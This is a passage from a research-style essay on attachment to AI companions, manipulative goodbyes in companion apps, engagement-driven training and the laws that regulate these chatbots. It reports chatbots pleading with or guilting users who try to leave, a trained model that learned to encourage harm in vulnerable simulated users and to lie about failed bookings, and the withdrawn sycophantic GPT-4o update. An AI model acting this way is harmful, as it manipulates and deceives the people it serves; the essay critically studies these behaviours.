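In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) makes the stronger claim that people's relationships with AI companions already show all the main signs of attachment. He argues that companions provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine features that other targets of attachment offer only in part. A companion app responds at any hour, seems to understand and rarely judges, whereas an empathetic friend may be asleep or disapproving and a favourite celebrity doesn't reply.

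De Freitas's evidence includes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users' posts on Reddit became sadder. He considers the evidence weakest for companions serving as a "secure base" for exploring the world.

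The findings support "hyper" attachment compared with apps and brands, but less so compared with living partners, since pets and family members still came first. Active Replika users are also a select group, because people who felt nothing for their companion have probably left. Attachment is to a particular partner, but when Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions chat once a week with a generic chatbot, by the third week their perceptions of it were converging with their perceptions of their own companions. Some of what people see in a companion may therefore come from their expectations of such systems, though this doesn't mean they would have accepted the generic chatbot as a replacement.

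De Freitas's more original argument is that when a companion claims to be lonely or hurt, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need care. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described a companion that repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. Such interviews show that some users feel responsible for an AI's feelings, but not how many do.

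De Freitas writes that AI companions are unique in engaging caregiving, although his own table of features also lists it for pets and people. AI companions may differ in that a company can decide when they express need. He makes two testable predictions. Increasing people's attachment to a companion should make its displays of distress better at keeping them in the conversation. And if caring for an AI replaces caring for people, users who feel more responsible for it should lose more human contact, even after accounting for how much comfort they seek from it.

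### Too much warmth, and the pull of word games

In the steering trial, people were less attached to the warmest chatbot than to the moderately warm one, which counts against a simple version of this argument, that stronger social cues always produce stronger attachment. Some users evidently resist a machine that is too affectionate. De Freitas could still be right, since people could become more attached to a moderately warm companion than to a celebrity or a car. The resistance also gives users little protection, because a developer could find the most appealing level of warmth by testing.

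*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared Replika with word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 40 of 65 people in the games group (62 per cent) had continued to play beyond the end of the trial, while 14 of 65 in the Replika group (22 per cent) had continued to use the chatbot. At that point, 26 people were still playing and six were still using Replika. If AI companions were exceptionally hard to give up, more people should have continued with Replika than with the games.

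The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company or support than the games group after one and two weeks, but not after three. The researchers interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But they asked participants only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, so either a friend or the chatbot could have met that desire.

A habit also differs from a bond, since someone can do a crossword every morning without missing it on holiday. The daily puzzles took only a few minutes, while a conversation with Replika has no set end. Participants had joined a paid study rather than sought a companion, so most may have had little use for one. An average can also hide a vulnerable minority. Most people who try heroin do not become addicted, but Robinson and Berridge note that between 25 and 40 per cent do. Six continuing users are too few to show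 whether any of them had become dependent on Replika.

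## Companion apps that resist a goodbye, and training for engagement

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, much as they would to a person. Some companion apps often reply by urging them to stay. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer, but mostly out of curiosity, irritation or politeness, with little sign that affection played a part. Training a chatbot to win approval or increase use can favour these replies even if the company never intended them, although nobody has established that this is why the apps produce them.

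### Goodbyes on six apps

The main evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and two colleagues. They first looked at users of three companion apps and found that nearly a quarter said goodbye before leaving, more often after longer conversations.

The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellbeing. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, it sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and they recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, starting afresh each time so that the app could not draw on earlier conversations.

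Two of the researchers sorted the replies and identified six manipulative tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?")
- implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?")
- pressing for an answer ("Wait, what? You're just going to leave?")
- hinting that the user will miss something ("before you go, I want to say one more thing")
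- restraining the user, for example by describing the chatbot grabbing their arm
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye

Flourish used none of these tactics. Among the other five apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The abstract reports 37 per cent of all 1,200 farewells, but the share would be 31 per cent with Flourish included. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was much larger than the team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

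The rate depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a polite host might also do. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may have been designed to be clingy. The apps were also responding to a near-stranger, and they may respond differently to someone who has used them for months.

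### How long people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot running on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered each person with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, assigned at random. Participants could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

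In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using a companion app and read either one of the same replies or a neutral one. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows these results and the share of manipulative replies in the app test that used each tactic. The shares total more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

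| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | none | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurting the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Missing something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraining the user | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
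| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five manipulative replies significantly increased the time people spent and the number of messages they sent. The paper's figure of "up to 14x" is the increase in messages when the chatbot hinted that it had something more to say. The multiple is large because people sent almost no messages after an ordinary farewell. The actual increase was about three messages and 80 seconds.

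The participants also hadn't decided to leave. A notice told them that their time was up and they had to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue. And an unfinished remark invites a response, unlike "take care". People might also have stayed to answer if Jessie had asked a neutral question, such as whether the text was large enough to read. That would have been a better comparison for measuring the effect of emotional pressure.

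### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues then tested which of these feelings statistically explained the extra chatting. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie hinted at something more. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects.

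Another experiment with 1,160 people supported the role of curiosity. After a 15-minute conversation, the hint raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. It worked just as well after five minutes of conversation, which suggests that it doesn't rely on a relationship. However, ten extra minutes are unlikely to create a bond, and the experiment didn't test the pleading reply, which might depend more on a relationship.

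Curiosity also accounts for only a small part of the effect. Its estimated contribution in this experiment was six or seven seconds, while the same hint had added about 82 seconds in the earlier experiment. People rated their feelings after chatting, so the ratings may be imprecise. But most of the extra time could have another cause, such as the habit of answering when somebody seems about to speak.

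Some people also seem to have replied out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. People responded politely in 43 per cent of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75 per cent. One participant reassured the pleading chatbot and told it to take care of itself. Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The pleading reply led to less than one extra message per person on average, so much of the engagement it produced may have been people saying goodbye again. The questionnaires did not measure politeness, so the researchers could not compare its influence with that of curiosity or anger.

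### Goodbyes in longer relationships

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 young adults who were, or had been, in romantic relationships with AI companions. A plea from a chatbot that someone met 15 minutes ago is a weaker test of whether operators can exploit a bond. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what the matter was, and the conversation turned to the chatbot's supposed worries.

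The most extreme case involved a woman whose companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role the chatbot was playing. It also backfired, making her afraid to try another AI relationship. The company still sold a product that could make such a threat, but the case is poor evidence that anyone designed the threat to keep her from leaving.

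Teenagers describe similar behaviour. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one said a character acted upset when they told it they would be away for a while. The researchers found that users could know the system was artificial and still feel responsible for it. Guilt may therefore have more influence in a long relationship than it did in the experiments with Jessie. We can't tell from these accounts how common such experiences are, because the interviewers sought out people with AI partners and had no comparison group.

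Chat logs are a larger but less direct source of evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. Romance may prolong conversations, or people may become romantic in conversations they already want to continue.

None of these studies measured hormones, heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity. The experiments with Jessie show that a reply can change what people do, but not that it works through the physiology of bonding. They suggest it doesn't need to, since curiosity can keep people talking to a chatbot they feel nothing for. To test whether a physical response plays a part, researchers could measure heart rate and skin conductance while long-term users say goodbye to their own companion and to an unfamiliar chatbot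 that sends the same pleading reply. If users reacted more strongly to their own companion and then stayed longer, that would be evidence that a bond was involved.

### Training on whether the user replies

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative replies came from developers' instructions, training to increase engagement, or some side effect of training. Chai Research, the maker of Chai, has described a system that could have favoured such replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company tried to make its chatbot more engaging.

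They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would keep people talking. In the simplest version, they labelled a reply "engaging" only if the user sent another message. The chatbot then drafted four replies at a time, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In live tests, this approach lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30 per cent.

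If a user says goodbye and the chatbot wishes them a good night, the user usually leaves, so the chatbot's reply is labelled a failure. If the chatbot instead asks why they are leaving so soon, its reply is labelled a success even if the user answers only that they have to get up early. The reward model could therefore score clingy farewells more highly even if nobody at the company wanted them.

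Chai nevertheless had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave any. Its system may have changed in the two years between the studies, or the reward model may have had little effect on farewells. Training on fiction could be a simpler explanation for the clinginess on other apps. Irvine and colleagues trained their chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Lovers in novels often beg each other to stay, and a model trained on fiction might imitate them without any training for engagement.

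### How a tactic for a few people can win

A tactic that puts most people off can still be profitable if the system uses it only on those who respond. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are especially vulnerable to pleading. After an ordinary goodbye, half of all users return the next day. After a pleading one, only 45 per cent of ordinary users return, because they find it irritating, but 90 per cent of the vulnerable users do. The expected number of return visits is then:

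ordinary goodbye for everyone: (980 × 0.50) + (20 × 0.50) = 500

pleading with everyone: (980 × 0.45) + (20 × 0.90) = 459

pleading only with the vulnerable: (980 × 0.50) + (20 × 0.90) = 508

If the system had to treat all users alike, training on return visits would favour an ordinary goodbye. But a language model can adapt to what each user writes. If vulnerable users show that they are vulnerable, for example by mentioning that they have nobody else to talk to, training can favour pleading with them to stay and saying an ordinary goodbye to everyone else. Training on thumbs-up ratings instead of return visits can have the same effect.

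The company would see return visits rise by less than 2 per cent, which looks like a small, harmless improvement. An employee who tried the app would probably get the ordinary goodbye. The calculation doesn't include whether the 20 people are better or worse off.

### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model. It talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as those users might. They then trained it to make highly rated replies more likely, and repeated the process over several rounds.

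In one set of conversations, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another set, it tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error, so after training it often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

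The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users were described as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave the rest appropriate advice. In other tests, the chatbot still targeted the vulnerable users when they were not described as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the rest.

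Two safeguards worked only partly. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began deceptively steering users away from making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

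Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. This would be expected if the harmful behaviour appears only with particular users, because a general test is unlikely to include them.

The experiment is limited because it used simulated users instead of real people. The researchers instructed them to reward harmful replies, so it can't show how many real users would do so. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, too short for a relationship to form. The experiment does show that even if only a few users reward harmful replies, ordinary training can produce a model that identifies those users and treats them differently. The researchers found that harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

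### Hearts and thumbs from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained on feedback from users of its live chatbot, Meta AI. They used the heart emoji that people can add to the chatbot's replies, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the following week. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

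They then compared three versions of the chatbot with real users. A version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7 per cent more of them than the original, and one with a larger weight received 28 per cent more. Its tone also became more "positive and bubbly". The paper's introduction states that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell somewhat in the researchers' own tests, and helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight.

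Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The people who give hearts therefore have a disproportionate influence on how the chatbot talks to everyone. Han and colleagues report that hearts are especially common in conversations about "AI bonding", recommendations and personal writing, so a company could make its chatbot more affectionate for all users because a small, attached group rewarded affection.

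When the researchers trained the chatbot too strongly to get hearts, it began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the training favoured saying goodbye. Training on Chai's labels would favour the opposite, even though both companies regarded their measure as a sign of satisfied users.

Training a chatbot to maximise return visits could favour yet another kind of farewell. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the older chatbot Zo, found that the people with the longest conversations came back less often, and the most frequent visitors had shorter conversations. The study can't show that long conversations drove people away. But "engagement" covers several measures, and a chatbot trained on one may do worse on another.

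Real users also sometimes approve of conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or making value judgements on their behalf, got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers warn that training on such ratings could create bad incentives, though they did not test this. The study also covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and they may have felt differently later.

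### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

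OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

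Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The users' positive reaction was not independent evidence that the update was safe, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked.

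This is the clearest example of user approval helping to push a widely used chatbot in a direction its maker didn't want. It is less informative about engagement, because OpenAI's account concerns ratings, and the company didn't say there that it trained the model to increase time spent or return visits. OpenAI also didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. To measure the ratings' effect, it would have had to train two otherwise identical versions, one with the ratings and one without.

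The account also provides no evidence about bonding. A person may enjoy flattery without becoming attached to the flatterer, and OpenAI did not report whether users relied on the update more or missed it when it was gone. Three days would have been too short to tell. The episode is relevant to exploitation because it shows that a company can release a manipulative chatbot by accident, and that users may not object at first.

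### Wellbeing as an alternative goal

Companies can reply that engagement and wellbeing need not conflict. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer and return because they find a chatbot captivating, as is often the case with entertainment. A company that annoys or harms its users may also lose them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

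Flourish, by contrast, produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts, so a chatbot can offer support and still let people leave. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and increasingly set boundaries or referred them to other help. This is the opposite of coaxing them to continue, although some might feel rejected.

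The last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues supports the argument that manipulation can be bad for business, but only with the cruder tactics. People who read the pleading or restraining reply were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. They also thought the company deserved more legal blame. Pressing for an answer had smaller effects. The hint that there was more to say, which had kept people longest, did not significantly increase any of these risks. A company that tracked complaints and cancellations might therefore drop the pleading and keep the hint.

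Recognising the tactic gives users some defence. According to the latest summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity keeps people chatting for less time when they sense an intention to manipulate them. But De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when a chatbot hints that they will miss something. In the experiment, participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they seem to notice it somewhat but not mind enough to leave.

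Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who felt manipulated by how it agreed with them, so they stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. These users are probably among the least vulnerable, because they noticed the problem and didn't much need the chatbot's company.

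The experiment on costs measured what people said they would do after reading a short exchange on an app they had never used. Someone who loves their companion may react differently. One man in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but went back because the characters seemed so lifelike. None of these studies followed real customers to see whether manipulative farewells made them cancel.

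Suppose the vulnerable users of the invented app with 1,000 users eventually tired of the pleading, and only 40 per cent of them were still returning after a month. The app would have 498 return visits instead of 500, and a company that tracked monthly use would have a reason to stop the pleading. If those users became dependent instead and 90 per cent kept returning, the company would have a reason to continue. To distinguish loyal customers from dependent ones, it would also have to find out how they were sleeping, whom they were seeing and whether they had tried to leave.

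## Legal rules for companion chatbots

A companion app that pleads with an adult user to stay in the conversation breaks no specific rule in California or New York. It probably breaks one in China, and whether it does in the European Union depends on the harm that follows. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, and New York's law on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide. Both states have since passed stricter laws for minors, which take effect in 2027. None of these laws requires proof that a chatbot changed anyone's hormones or heart rate.

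| Law | Starts | Whom it protects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | all users | attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | all users, with extra rules for known minors | lawsuits by injured people, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | all users, with extra rules for minors and older people | government agencies, which can suspend services and impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan |
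| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | everyone | mainly national authorities, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| New York's law for minors | 1 January 2027 | under-18s, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California's Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | under-18s | public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child for each violation, and lawsuits by harmed children |

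### Notices and crisis protocols

SB 243 covers chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker calls it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions.

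The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a companion more narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must have all three features to qualify, so a company might avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions.

LOVOT and PARO probably fall outside both laws because they don't talk. Most of the hormone research concerns robots, so the laws leave out some of the machines whose effects on the body have been studied most directly.

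New York and California both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York's requirement is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires operators to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must show this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. For users they know are minors, California operators must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

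An app could follow all these rules and still tell an adult who tries to leave that it exists only for them. A Californian who sued over that message would have to show that the company broke a notice or protocol rule and that the violation injured them. Neither law restricts training a chatbot to maximise replies or return visits. From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they made each year, but not how long people chatted or what happened when they tried to leave.

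### Stricter rules for minors in 2027

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) on 28 October. The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, except systems confined to tasks such as customer service. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, and operators must withhold these features from any user whose age they have not checked.

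Several features banned by New York's law match the tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user or make emotional appeals. Claiming to be hurt by a goodbye would probably break all three rules, and describing itself grabbing the user's arm would at least suggest that it is alive. The law is least clear about the tactic that kept people chatting longest, hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say, because this requires neither emotion nor a claim to a relationship.

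California's new law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supports it. According to GovBuddy's text of *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They must also act against excessive flattery, simulated romance, and requests to buy things that are framed as necessary to keep the relationship going.

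These rules cover the farewell tactics better, because a chatbot can discourage a child from taking a break by leaving a remark unfinished, without any emotional appeal. But a prosecutor would have to show that the company's safeguards were unreasonable, for example because it had never tested how the chatbot answered a goodbye. A single clingy reply would not be enough. New York's wording is stricter, because a feature counts as unsafe if it generates a banned output "at any point" in an interaction.

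A prosecutor in California can seek penalties without proving that a child was harmed, but a family that sues must show actual harm. If the harm is emotional, it must amount to serious distress. A child who merely stayed two minutes longer because of a hint would have no grounds to sue.

The two states also treat training differently. New York bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company can therefore still legally train a chatbot for engagement if its outputs don't override the guardrails, and the company largely decides what those are. But if the attorney general wins a case, a court can order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The company would then lose the benefit of the training as well as money.

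California requires operators to document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to undergo independent audits from 2029. Operators must give auditors the documents they need, so an auditor might discover that training had rewarded pleading. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, and this exemption probably covers many dedicated companion apps.

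California will also, by default, limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limits address the concern that chatbots displace other activities. There is less evidence for the memory rule, since memory made little difference to most outcomes in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, although that trial involved adults.

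Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. Unless another law covers the six months in between, California operators will have no specific duty during that time to remind children to take breaks. The crisis protocol for all users will remain.

### China's right to leave

Dependence was an explicit concern in China before the current rules. Policy discussions often cited the Character.ai case, and a national safety framework listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The resulting rules apply to services that imitate a person's personality and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and other services without such interaction, and probably don't reach providers based abroad (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules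 for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

Article 19 is the most direct rule against farewell tactics in any of these laws. When a user asks to leave, through the screen, by voice or by typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A regulator would have to prove that the user had asked to leave, but not that the user was attached, upset or harmed. A provider might argue that "I think I'll log off now" is conversation rather than a command. If the rule covers ordinary goodbyes, it forbids hints meant to keep the user there as clearly as it forbids pleas to stay.

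The rules on dependence are harder to apply. In the complete Japanese translation published by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), Article 8 bans excessively catering to users so as to induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. A regulator may therefore have to prove both dependence and damage, and connect them to the chatbot's behaviour. The loneliness trials show how difficult this is, even with thousands of participants.

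Article 10 forbids providers to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. An internal document stating such a goal would be strong evidence of a violation. But a company that trains its chatbot to increase return visits can reply that its goal is to satisfy customers. The rule would restrict training much more if regulators inferred a company's goal from what its training rewards.

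Providers also need separate consent to train on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. This could keep some of the most intimate chats out of training, although people often agree to such requests without reading them. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service.

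The fines are small. The maximum for a violation that harms someone's life or health is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. For a service with 100,000 monthly users, that is:

200,000 yuan / 100,000 users = 2 yuan per user

Suspension is a more serious threat, as is removal from app stores, which must check that the services they list have completed their assessments.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the measures for vague definitions and for identifying vulnerable groups too narrowly. They propose taking users' mental state into account. This would be an improvement, because the special protections apply to minors and older people, while a recently bereaved man of 40 may be more vulnerable than either. In the 2024 training experiment, the chatbot identified vulnerable simulated users from what they wrote, without needing their age.

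### What the EU ban requires

The EU's AI Act bans certain practices for any kind of AI system, so it can apply to a robot that doesn't talk. The first ban in Article 5 has several conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them.

The system must use a technique that is subliminal, meaning it works beyond a person's consciousness, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A picture that flashes too briefly to notice would be subliminal. A pleading farewell could be manipulative, but it would not be subliminal because the user reads it.

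The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, it must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. Under the Act's introductory notes, significant harm includes serious effects on physical health, mental health and finances.

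A regulator could probably argue that the farewell hint is manipulative, and the experiment shows that people stayed longer because of it. It would be harder to show that the hint impaired their ability to decide, since curiosity is an ordinary reason to keep reading. The harm is the biggest obstacle. Suppose a user loses 80 seconds every evening for a year:

80 × 365 = 29,200 seconds, or about 8 hours

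Eight hours a year is annoying but hardly significant harm. The case would be much stronger if records showed that a man repeatedly tried to quit an app, that pleas drew him back, and that he lost his job or savings as a result.

The word "purposefully" does not necessarily exempt a company whose chatbot learned to plead by accident, because the ban covers effects as well as aims and the provider need not have intended the harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. Training for engagement is not illegal in itself, but a company can't safely ignore the behaviour that results.

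A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. It is unclear whether loneliness counts as a social situation. The Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities.

Neither ban requires bodily evidence, because the conditions concern decisions and harm. A regulator could rely on chat logs, internal documents and experiments in which some users received an ordinary goodbye. Bodily evidence would not be enough either. Watching a good film can raise heart rate, and a rise in heart rate or oxytocin does not show that someone's judgement was impaired.

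Physiological evidence could still help in a case about subliminal techniques, by showing that people responded to something they hadn't noticed. The breathing robot comes close, but students could feel it breathing against their chests, so the cue was not hidden even if they didn't notice its effect on their heart rate.

### The federal inquiry and the lawsuits

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes such investigations as part of the scrutiny that shaped the state laws. The FTC inquiry is a study, not an accusation, but the companies' answers could show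 whether they counted long conversations as a success regardless of how users fared.

The FTC could also act against manipulative farewells as an unfair practice. It would have to prove that they cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A company could argue that anyone can avoid the injury by closing the app. Evidence of a bond might weaken that argument, because a person who becomes distressed whenever they try to leave can't avoid the injury as easily as a casual user.

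Lawsuits have addressed dependence more directly. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply involved with a chatbot on the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the product's design was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the boy's attachment or his death. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence.

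In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Levy reports that they accuse it of hurting children and deceiving adults. These laws apply whether or not a chatbot counts as a companion, so they are useful against general-purpose chatbots. The states will still need evidence of what OpenAI did and what harm followed.

Some politicians treat the question of design as settled. In a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of California's bill, said that the platforms "are designed to create dependency". Her statement doesn't distinguish this from dependence that a company causes unintentionally, a distinction lawyers must make when they have to prove intent.

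### Whether reminders help

The most common rule in these laws is disclosure that the chatbot is a machine. People need to know this to make a sensible choice about confiding in it, but established users already know it.

The effect of these rules also depends on how they count time. Suppose a woman chats for 45 minutes before work, an hour at lunch and two and a half hours in the evening, a total of four and a quarter hours. If each session counts separately, New York's law would give her one notice that day, at the start of the first session. The law does not define how long a pause must be to end an interaction, so an operator could choose a definition that produces fewer notices. China's measures require a reminder about usage time after two hours of continuous use, so she would get one in the evening. For a child in California with the same schedule, the 2027 defaults would end the evening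 session after 15 minutes, when the child reached the daily limit.

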